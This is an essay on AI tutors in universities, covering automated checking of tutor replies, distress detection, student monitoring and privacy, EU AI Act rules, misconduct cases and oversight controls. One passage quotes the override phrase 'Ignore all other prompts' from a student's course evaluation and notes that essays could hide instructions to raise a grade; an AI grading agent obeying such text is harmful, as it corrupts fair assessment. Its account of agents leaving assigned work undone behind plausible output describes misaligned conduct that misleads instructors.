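In *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025) describe a course assistant they built partly because educators rarely oversee what language models tell students. By spring 2024, about 2,000 students in six computer science courses at three American universities had used it. Instructors could set rules for its replies and see statistics on its use. The researchers checked quality by labelling 200 conversations per course by hand. They judged most of the sampled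 replies correct and helpful, and a small share wrong or unhelpful. Several of the researchers work for HiTA AI, the company behind the assistant, so an outside check would be more convincing.

Even a random sample of 200 replies can miss a rare fault. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance that the sample contains no dangerous replies is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent.

Software can score every reply an AI tutor gives. In *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), a second language model scores the tutor's replies for how faithfully they follow the course content. The score was 0.685 in one course and 0.499 in another. Tests with simulated students had covered only the first course, so they could not have revealed the gap. Staff can use low scores to choose which replies to check, though a low-scoring reply may still be correct if the tutor drew on general knowledge.

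Both methods find errors after students have read them. DeanLLM, first called "Dean of LLM Tutors", is a design for checking feedback before it is sent. One model writes comments on a student's assignment. A second model, the "dean", reads the assignment, the student's work and the comments, then scores the comments on 16 points. Six concern content, such as clarity and specificity, and seven concern teaching value, such as whether the comments suggest a next step. The other three cover false content (misreading the student's work, self-contradiction and factual error). The dean then approves the comments, picks the best of several versions or triggers a new one.

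Qian and colleagues tested the dean on AI feedback that three experienced researchers had already labelled. They report accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

| Reviewer | Accuracy, all 16 points | Accuracy, false content | Kappa, false content |
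|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, trained on human labels | 79.8% | 81.3% | 0.36 |
| o3-pro, given examples | 74.3% | 86.0% | 0.43 |
| Human reviewers, average | 78.3% | 89.7% | 0.70 |

The trained reviewer matched the humans overall but was much worse at finding false content, which is the main reason to have a reviewer. Its 81.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that it can find such errors, because most feedback contains none and a reviewer that approved everything would also score well.

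Even these comparisons may overstate the software's performance. The human figures are rough because they come from only 16 practice items. The human reviewers could consult assessments from o3 and o3-pro while labelling false content, which may have raised o3-pro's apparent agreement with the reviewers. The test used imitation coursework, and no feedback reached a student. It covered single comments on finished assignments, but many tutoring failures develop over a long conversation.

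An automated reviewer is still worth adding where a wrong rejection means only a few seconds' delay and a second attempt. Staff still need to sample conversations themselves to find out what the reviewer misses. The reviewer also has to read the student's message to judge the reply, so if it runs on another company's model, that company receives the student's words too.

### Searching for students in danger

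Software that searches messages for serious distress faces a different difficulty, because such messages are very rare. The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose students send a tutor 100,000 messages in a term, and 10 of them show serious distress. A detector catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Serious distress (10) | 9 | 1 |
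| All other messages (99,990) | About 1,000 | About 98,990 |

Staff would receive about 1,009 alarms, of which nine, or one in 112, would be real. Most would be false even though the detector wrongly flags only one ordinary message in 100, because there are almost 10,000 ordinary messages for every serious one. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary message in 11,000.

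Staff would need about 168 hours to read all the alarms at ten minutes each. They would receive 67 alarms a week over a 15-week term, many of them at night, when students work and a delay matters most. Someone who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may also read the next one less carefully.

The harm to privacy is even greater. If 500 students each sent 200 of the 100,000 messages, and false alarms fell at random, each student would have about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of having at least one harmless message flagged. In practice false alarms would cluster, for instance around students who write about "killing" processes, so fewer students would be affected. Even so, a system meant to show staff only exceptional cases could show them private messages from a large part of the class.

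A second check can reduce staff workload. Suppose another model rereads each flagged message with its context, keeps 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly keeps 5 per cent of the others. Staff would see about 8 real cases and 50 false ones, which is under ten hours' work. The two checks together would miss about two of the ten real cases instead of one. These figures assume that the second model does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

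The detector can also have the tutor acknowledge what the student wrote and give the campus crisis contacts, without alerting a person. A false alarm then takes only a few seconds of the student's time, and nobody reads the message. The university could reserve human alerts for the clearest cases. Students need to know whether a flag alerts staff or only changes the tutor's reply, because someone who believes that staff are watching may wait for help that nobody is sending.

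### Whether being watched changes what students ask

The university's duty of care and the tutor's errors are both reasons to monitor conversations closely. The university chose the tutor and invited students to confide their difficulties to it, so it would be hard to excuse storing a message in which a student planned suicide and leaving it unread. Faulty replies also harm students until someone finds them. But monitoring protects students only if someone is available to act on what it finds, and only if students keep writing messages that would reveal a problem.

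Supporters of limited monitoring argue that a tutor is useful partly because nobody is judging. A student interviewed for Route Fifty's *University students feel ‘anxious, confused and distrustful’ about AI in the classroom* (2025) liked being able to ask ChatGPT as many questions as they wanted, and other students found it less intimidating than office hours. In Times Higher Education's *‘Guard rails needed’ as big tech targets students with AI tutors*, Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, says AI tutors feel "a bit safer" to many people. *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025) argues that students who know that everything they write may be stored and analysed could become less willing to learn by trial and error.

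There is little direct evidence for this in university courses. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides base their concern on general research on how people behave when observed, and apply it to tutors only tentatively. Ma and colleagues collected opinions in a three-hour workshop and did not observe whether students asked less over time. The best evidence is Jonathon Penney's 2016 finding that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Those readers feared a government, while students mostly fear embarrassment or a lower mark, so the effect on students could be very different in size.

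An experiment could settle much of this. A course could randomly assign students to one of two groups, with the instructor actually able to read individual conversations in one and only class totals in the other. Researchers could then compare how often students admit confusion, how many basic questions they ask and how many say they have moved to a private chatbot. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to assume that some students will hold back, especially those most afraid of looking weak.

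However students react to monitoring, a university that keeps no logs also has none that could leak or turn up in a lawsuit. But a university that falsely assured students that it kept no logs would deserve to lose their trust. Researchers gave a similar false assurance in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), telling some participants that a chatbot would not retain their conversations while logging every message for debugging and word counts.

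Removing names from stored logs gives students limited protection. In a class of 300, one student in 50 might commute from a certain town, one in 10 might work nights and one in 20 might be repeating the course. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of students who fit all three is 300 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 0.03. A student whose log includes all three is therefore almost certainly the only one who fits, and a classmate or instructor may recognize them. Tutors that also capture files and terminal output, as SENSAI does, record more details that could identify a student.

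The arguments for and against monitoring conflict less than they appear to, because each is strongest for a different purpose. Staff can check the tutor's replies using samples with names removed, and software can scan conversations for signs of danger without showing instructors anything. The evidence gives little support for letting instructors browse named transcripts, which may make students less candid and adds little to what summaries and samples provide.

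### The EU ban on inferring emotions

A university might want software that detects when students are bored, anxious or frustrated. In the European Union, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans the use of AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding.

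The ban is narrower than its wording suggests. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that it covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. The guidelines exclude written text, so the ban does not apply to a program that infers a student is upset from the words "I give up, this is hopeless".

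HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines treat inferring emotions from keystrokes as part of the ban, so the ban can apply to how a student typed a message even when it does not apply to the words. FLoRA, the writing platform at Monash, recorded keystrokes, and a European course that used such records to detect frustration would probably break the law. Similarly, when students speak to a tutor, inferring emotions from a transcript of their words may be allowed, while inferring them from tone of voice is not. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the guidelines' examples include inferring students' interest and attention, so the ban clearly covers watching students through a webcam for this purpose.

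The exceptions are also narrow. Therapeutic uses qualify only if the product is a certified medical device, and the safety exception covers threats to life and health, not fraud or threats to property. Neither exception allows general monitoring of well-being, such as checks for stress or burnout. Data collected under an exception cannot serve any other purpose, so a university could not pass it to an instructor or use it in a misconduct case.

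Tiredness and pain do not count as emotions under the ban. The ban mentions emotions but not intentions, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether detecting an intention, such as suicidal intent, from biometric data falls under it. It is also unclear how the ban applies to products that can infer emotions but have a different main purpose.

A detector that reads only text still has to comply with the GDPR, and a record that a student may be suicidal would probably count as health data, which gets extra protection. The AI Act also treats some educational systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate learning outcomes or detect forbidden behaviour during tests. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for such systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A program that, unlike the one at Bangalore, scored transcripts for a grade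 could well be subject to these duties.

### A log that appears to show cheating

Suppose a programming course lets students ask its tutor for hints but not solutions. A marker notices that one student's code looks different from their earlier work and asks to see the log. It shows that the student wrote "just give me the function" at 11.40 pm, the tutor provided it, and the student submitted almost identical code at 11.52 pm.

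Asking for a solution is weak evidence of attempted cheating by itself. Tompkins and colleagues counted about 16 direct requests for a solution per student, on average, in SENSAI's log. If each request counted as attempted cheating, many students in a typical class would be offenders. Many of these requests probably come from tired students who would accept a hint if they were offered one.

The tutor's reply needs checking too. SENSAI's log can contain "thinking" that the platform never showed the student, so a solution in the log does not prove that the student saw it. The student may also have written the function first and then asked for the tutor's version to compare, which saved drafts would show but the chat log might not. Someone else may have used the account. If the university's own tutor did give the student a complete solution, against the rule, that does not excuse copying, but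 it is a reason for a lighter penalty, as it would be if a teaching assistant had given out the answer.

Automated labels should play no part in a decision about an accused student. GPT-5.2's labels for SENSAI queries agreed with human labels with a kappa of 0.82, close to the 0.84 between two human coders. This is good enough to describe how a class uses a tutor, but the labels would sometimes be wrong about an individual student, who could not question the model about its reasons.

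Under a fair procedure, the student would see the complete log, not selected lines, and explain the code in person. Someone other than the instructor should decide. The log and the matching code make a strong case if the student cannot explain the function and has no drafts, but a weak one if they explain it well and have drafts that predate the reply, regardless of what they typed at 11.40.

Whether the marker should have been able to open the log depends on what students knew. If the university told them that it kept conversations to improve teaching, using them as evidence breaks that promise. Critics can reply that ignoring clear proof is unfair to students who did their own work. This objection justifies opening a log when the submitted work has already raised suspicion, provided students knew from the start that this could happen. It does not justify searching everyone's logs for suspicious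 requests. Such a search would catch students who used the official tutor but miss those who used ChatGPT in private, which would teach the next class to use ChatGPT in private too. One of the Kyushu students warned that using summaries as signs of plagiarism could set teachers and students against each other and make students less willing to use AI tools.

Research copies of the logs should never be used in misconduct cases, because students shared them for a different purpose and few would share them again if they were used this way. But students should be able to use their own logs to defend themselves. A student wrongly accused of handing in ChatGPT's work may have no better evidence than a record of three hours of failed attempts and increasingly specific questions.

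## Responsibility when a tutor serves many courses

If a university's AI tutor gives out solutions against the course's rules, someone has to answer for what the tutor did as well as for the student's copying. The instructor is usually said to remain responsible. Whether that is fair depends on what the instructor can see and do.

### What responsibility requires

It is fair to hold someone responsible for an AI tutor's behaviour if they know what it does, can change it and can stop it. To know what it does, they must have seen its instructions and enough of its replies to notice a fault. To change it, they need the access and skill to correct a fault. To stop it, they must be able to switch it off while the course carries on, which is difficult once lectures or staffing depend on the tutor.

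These conditions identify who can prevent harm, but not who owes the student a remedy. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about fares. A university would find it just as hard to blame its AI tutor for giving a student the wrong exam date. Instructors who could have read the tutor's settings also have a poor excuse for not knowing them.

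The usual statement can be largely true for a single course. Simmhan wrote the instructions for the Bangalore agent and supplied new topics every week, so he knew most of what shaped its behaviour and could change it. He did not control the model, and he knew less about the agent's replies because he saw only class totals. He could have withdrawn the agent at any time, but it delivered most of the content in class, so he would have had to start lecturing again at the next session.

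The statement is much less accurate for a campus-wide service. Tsinghua University introduced AI teaching assistants in September 2023 and built them into about 117 courses in 40 departments, according to the university's *The five best things about Tsinghua’s new AI teaching assistant*. Lecturers compiled the textbooks, papers and class materials that the assistants draw their answers from. A central team spent more than a year refining the model and designed how it teaches, including when it answers a question with another question.

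A thermodynamics lecturer can correct a wrong handout, but probably can't change the tutor's tendency to answer questions with questions. The central team can change that tendency, but may not notice that it confuses students in one thermodynamics course. Neither has enough knowledge and control to be responsible for the whole tutor. Lecturers can stop the tutor in their own courses only if the service gives each of them a switch, and a university that wants its lecturers to be responsible should make sure that it does.

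Tsinghua's guiding principles for AI in education, published after the assistants were in use, fit this division fairly well on one point. The university advises instructors to decide how AI should be used in each course, explain the rules at the start of the semester and remain responsible for AI-generated teaching materials. Instructors can check a generated handout before giving it to the class, which nobody can do with a tutor's live replies to students. Tsinghua lists responsibility for AI grading among the questions that led to the principles, but in its announcement it assigns instructors responsibility only for teaching materials.

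### What changes with scale

A bad edit to the system prompt affects one class when a course runs its own tutor, but on a shared service it can reach every class the same day. If 117 courses each have 2,000 conversations a term, and an edit causes a dangerous reply in one conversation in 10,000, about 23 students would receive one. Roughly four in five courses would have no case, and most of the others would have just one, which the instructor might take for a fluke. If every report reached the central team, it could see the pattern more easily than any single instructor.

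Instructors also overlook the settings. Nearly all instructors in the Maryland trial kept the default mode, which answered questions directly. On a shared service, whoever sets the default makes a teaching decision for thousands of students, possibly without realizing it.

The supplier gains bargaining power as more courses depend on its product. If rebuilding and retesting the tutor takes 20 hours per course, moving 117 courses to another supplier takes 2,340 hours, more than a year's work for one person. A supplier that knows this can ask for a higher price at renewal. The university has the most bargaining power before it signs, when it can offer a large contract and is still free to choose another supplier. Tsinghua has since extended AI to more than 390 courses and connects several models to a common layer, with subject knowledge and teaching applications built separately on top. This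 reduces its dependence on any one model, though each course would still need testing after a change of model.

A department's budget can also come to depend on an AI tutor. The University of Virginia used AI teaching assistants to expand a cognitive science course from 40 places to 120, according to EdScoop's *AI teaching assistants help U. Virginia expand course availability*. The course carried no credit, though it counted towards a research requirement in psychology. If the assistants taught badly and the university withdrew them, 80 students could lose their places. In a credit-bearing course, a department that had used the extra capacity to avoid hiring staff might feel unable to stop using the tutor even after finding a serious fault.

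### Tutors that can act

A student can ignore a bad reply from a tutor, but an agent's mistakes can affect students who have never opened the tutor. An agent is a system that can carry out tasks in other software, so it may be able to enter a mark, change the lecture slides or email the class. In *AI Agents in Higher Education*, Burley (2025) argues that ethical concerns grow as systems become more autonomous and deal more directly with students, and asks who is accountable when a person and a machine share the work of evaluation.

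One task on the mock course website where Chen and colleagues tested agents shows how such a mistake can go unnoticed. An economics instructor asks for help with the topics a class found hardest on an old midterm. The agent must revise a particular set of slides and write a short quiz, then notify the class. A newer quiz is easier to find than the midterm but covers the wrong topics.

GPT-5.5 completed the chain. GLM-5.1 produced plausible economics material but left the assigned slides unchanged, and Gemini 3.1 Pro edited the right slides but omitted some of the required figures or diagrams. An instructor who glanced at GLM-5.1's work could easily have approved it, because the material looked fine but was in the wrong place. Models averaged 0.321 out of 1 across the benchmark's six longest workflows, compared with 0.559 for the other website tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so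 these scores probably understate what agents can now do. But staff also have less reason to check a more capable agent's work carefully.

Chen and colleagues recommend treating such agents as "bounded delegates" that keep the evidence for important actions, show what they changed, check the result and ask for approval when they lack evidence or authority. The right limit depends on how easily staff can undo a mistake:

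| Power | A plausible mistake | Can staff undo it? | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | A low mark for an unusual but correct solution | Usually, if someone notices before grades are final | A person decides every mark that counts |
| Altering materials | An answer key posted with the homework | The file, but not what students have read | The agent edits a draft and the instructor publishes it |
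| Contacting students | A warning about failing sent to the wrong student | No | A person approves any message about an individual |

Approval means little if an instructor can give it with one click. If an agent proposes marks for 300 essays, checking them at two minutes each takes ten hours. An instructor who approves all 300 in a minute has the authority to change the marks but knows nothing about them, and so does not meet the first condition of responsibility.

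Students also have a reason to manipulate grading agents. At the University of Washington Bothell, one student opened an anonymous course evaluation with "Ignore all other prompts", believing that a language model would read it. The student used the trick to make a thoughtful complaint about AI-generated course materials. But a student who expected an agent to enter grades could hide an instruction in an essay to get a higher one.

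### Who should decide

Instructors have the best claim to decide how a tutor teaches. In *Who should decide what AI does in the lecture hall?*, an essay for the British think tank HEPI, Bond and Sheba (2026) argue that an AI tutor makes teaching decisions when it picks the next question, gives a hint or holds back an answer. In their view, a university that leaves these decisions to a supplier gives up control over how its students are taught. They describe Duologue, a tool built at City St George's, University of London, that asks the student a question and follows each answer with another question.

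Bond and Sheba are promoting their own project, and their argument supports giving teachers control of AI tutors better than it supports universities building their own software. Tom Chatfield, an outside author and philosopher, led the work on Duologue's teaching approach, with academics from several subjects. A lecturer elsewhere in the university who adopts it may have no more say over its questions than over those in a product the university bought. Bond and Sheba accept that most universities can't build their own tutor, and suggest that bodies such as Jisc, which provides technology services to British universities, could support shared development. Smaller universities would then influence the design, but individual instructors would still need settings they could change.

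Unions add that a campus-wide tool changes instructors' work whether or not they use it. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities, to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. The contract cost about $17 million over 18 months, while the system faced budget cuts. The California Faculty Association filed an unfair labour practice charge, arguing that the university had introduced its AI initiative without properly consulting faculty.

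University leaders defended the deal as a way to give every student the same access, whatever their campus or income. This is a good reason for a central contract, since an instructor cannot negotiate one and students should not have to pay for better help, but it does not justify leaving instructors out of decisions about teaching. ChatGPT Edu is a general chatbot, not a course tutor, but giving it to everyone affects homework even in courses whose instructors never asked for it. The two sides were partly arguing about different decisions, namely whether to buy access and how AI should change academic work.

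The conflict extended beyond California. In a survey the American Association of University Professors published in 2025, 71 per cent of respondents said administrators overwhelmingly led discussions of AI at their institutions. The respondents were about 500 of the association's members, who may be more critical than other academics. Tsinghua consulted more widely on its principles. It interviewed over 100 students and instructors before its teaching and degree committees reviewed the text, though the university still made the decision.

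Students have a claim because they bear the consequences. In one class at Washington Bothell, for example, a "Student Bill of AI Rights" bound the instructor and required a way to appeal AI grades. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* explains that he met this requirement by giving students full credit for handing in the in-class exercises that an AI system scored, so its scores could not affect a grade. Some students still objected, and one wrote that "it felt like I was being taught by Claude".

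The agreement could work because the instructor controlled everything in it. He could not have kept all his promises on a campus-wide service. For example, he had agreed to solve every AI-generated problem before setting it, but he would have no time to do that if a tutor wrote new practice problems during a conversation. Students would need an agreement with the university, and probably seats on the committee that chooses the tutor.

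Suppliers understand the model best and are often the only ones who can change it, so they are responsible for giving notice of updates and fixing faults. But they have a commercial interest in heavier use and do not know the course. Regulators can set minimum duties that a university cannot bargain away, but they cannot judge whether a hint suits a calculus class. The sensible division is for leaders to decide what the university buys, instructors to decide whether and how their courses use it, and students to have a vote on the rules that protect them. Letting instructors decline the tutor would leave some students without it, which seems acceptable while evidence of its benefits is mixed.

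### When EU law treats a tutor as high-risk

The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems but attaches special duties to them. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current text, which lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the level of education someone should receive, and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests. A tutor may evaluate learning outcomes every few minutes, so whether it counts as high-risk depends largely on what "evaluating" means.

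The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. They treat only the first as high-risk. For the functions a tutor might have, this gives:

| Function | Classification under the draft |
|---|---|
| Explaining, giving hints and commenting on practice | Not high-risk |
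| Adjusting the difficulty of exercises | Not high-risk |
| Showing instructors who is making progress | Not high-risk, unless it affects grades |
| Grading work that counts | High-risk |
| Writing reports that a teacher uses when setting grades | High-risk |
| Placing students in a beginners' or advanced course | High-risk |
| Watching for cheating in a supervised exam | High-risk |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | Not high-risk |

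Minor tasks, such as averaging marks that a course has already recorded, are exempt unless the system profiles students. The scores at Bothell would probably not have made that system high-risk, because they never counted.

The draft guidelines are less convincing about tutors that adapt to the student. The Act covers evaluation "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe what an adaptive tutor does. The European Commission still places adaptive systems outside the category because they generally do not make final decisions about a student's education. That is a reasonable reading of the law's purpose, but the guidelines are not binding even when final, and a court could read the Act more broadly.

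A tutor's classification can also change without any change to its software. An ordinary tutor may become high-risk if a lecturer starts using its weekly reports to award participation marks. Under Article 25 of the Act, a university that changes a system's purpose in this way can take on the duties of a provider, including technical documentation and risk management. These duties are much heavier than those of a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system. A university that builds its own grading tutor would normally also be the provider.

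The deployer's duties match the three conditions of responsibility quite closely. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a university, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the university has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately and tell students when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them.

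Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A university planning to delete logs sooner would need to check which rule applies. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public universities to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, and its *Recital 96* extends this to private bodies that provide public services such as education.

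Most of these duties start only on 2 December 2027, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Replacing the backend model might well count as a significant change, so a university should not assume that an old tutor stays exempt.

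European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by then. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the delay does not affect the transparency duties for AI that talks directly to people. Since 2 August 2026, suppliers have therefore had to make sure students know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

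### The American position

The United States has no federal law that classifies educational AI by risk. A university that lets an AI tutor grade essays has no general federal duty to name someone to oversee it, assess it before use or report its failures. Privacy, disability and discrimination laws still apply. In July 2025, the Department of Education told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI tutoring if they followed existing rules. Colorado passed a law in 2024 covering AI decisions about access to education, but legislators postponed it before it took effect.

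Some older rules limit how far a tutor can replace an instructor. An online course counts as distance education for federal student aid only if students have regular and substantive interaction with an instructor, whom the regulation defines as a qualified individual. A course taught mainly by an AI tutor could instead count as a correspondence course, for which aid is more restricted. A 2024 California law also requires the instructor of record in a community college course to be a qualified person. Students there will therefore have a human to complain to, but the law doesn't give that instructor access to the tutor's settings.

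American universities therefore have to use contracts and policies to set the duties that the AI Act will impose on European ones. The difference is large for grading but smaller for ordinary tutoring, because a tutor that only gives hints would avoid the high-risk duties in Europe too. An American university with students in Europe may also come under the Act, which can apply to organisations abroad when people in the EU use a system's output.

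### Controls that make responsibility real

The first control is a named owner for each tutor, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A committee can set rules, but someone must be available to switch off the tutor at any hour. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It calls for a named reviewer, the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention and a route for passing problems on. For a campus service, the owner should control the shared settings, and each instructor should be able to switch off the tutor in their own course.

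A register of tutors should record each tutor's courses, model version, powers, data recipients, owner and last test. When a supplier announces a fault, staff can then find the affected courses in minutes. A register costs little, but it goes out of date quickly if instructors see it as paperwork. The university can prevent this by refusing to connect unregistered tutors to the course website. Students should also be able to read the register.

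Staged release means giving an update to a few courses before the rest. In the earlier example, suppose 12 of the 117 courses try it for two weeks of a 15-week term, and their students have about 3,200 conversations with the tutor. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 100 would appear about 32 times. A fault that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would have only a 27 per cent chance of appearing. Staged release protects well against common faults, but it can't replace deliberate tests for rare and dangerous ones. The first courses should include a mix of subjects, and their students should know they are going first.

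An incident route sets out where students and staff can report a harmful reply and what happens next. Students need a way to report that does not go through the person who grades them. If an AI tutor wrongly tells a student that an exam is open-book, the instructor can correct that student, but the tutor may have told others the same thing. The tutor's owner should search the logs for similar replies, warn everyone who received one, fix the cause and add the case to the test questions. If the exam has already taken place, the department also has to decide what to do about the marks of students who relied on the wrong answer.

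Universities should also publish their evaluations, including unfavourable ones like Maryland's, before they renew a contract. A university that has spent millions on a tool has a reason to prefer student satisfaction figures, so it should announce beforehand what it will measure and make sure the contract lets it publish. Evaluation by people outside the project would be more convincing, though it costs more and takes longer.

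### A stopping rule in use

A stopping rule states in advance what result will lead staff to pause the tutor. If the tutor even once encourages self-harm or exposes one student's messages to another, the person on call should switch it off at once and investigate afterwards. Slower harms, such as students doing less of their coursework, require a comparison, because participation falls during most terms anyway.

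Suppose a university gives an optional tutor to 20 randomly chosen course sections, withholds it from another 20, and measures the share of assigned online work that students complete. Unlike recorded participation, which fell at Maryland, this share does not drop just because an instructor sets fewer quizzes.

Nobody has the tutor in the first two weeks, so staff can check that the groups start out alike. Judging by earlier years, changes in completion from this starting point vary between sections with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between the groups is then 8 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 2.5 points. The rule is to pause if completion has fallen by at least 5 points more with the tutor than without it, at either of two checks:

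| Time | With tutor | Without tutor | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 82% | 82% | 0 | Switch the tutor on |
| End of week 5 | 76% | 79% | 3 points | Continue, but add no more sections |
| End of week 8 | 69% | 77% | 8 points | Pause |

If the tutor makes no difference, the two checks together have at most about a 5 per cent chance of causing an unnecessary pause. Checking every week would find harm sooner but produce more false alarms unless the threshold were higher. If the tutor lowers completion by 8 points, each check has about an 88 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance is only about a third for a 4-point fall, so passing both checks would not prove the tutor harmless.

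At the end of week 8, the owner switches the tutor off in all 20 sections, tells students why and reminds them of office hours and other help. Staff then look for other explanations, such as a website fault that mainly affected those sections. They also compare the groups' marks on a supervised quiz, because students might be skipping exercises they no longer need. The tutor returns only if someone outside the project agrees in writing that the explanation is good enough, because the people who bought or built the tutor could otherwise explain away any result.

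The strongest objection to a pause is that students lose the tutor's help, perhaps just before an exam. That harm is real but modest when the tutor is optional and the course still has its lectures and teaching assistants. When the tutor is the main instructor, a pause can do more damage than a small fall in completion, so before the course begins the university needs to have a person ready to take over the teaching. Otherwise the owner may be unable to follow the stopping rule in practice.
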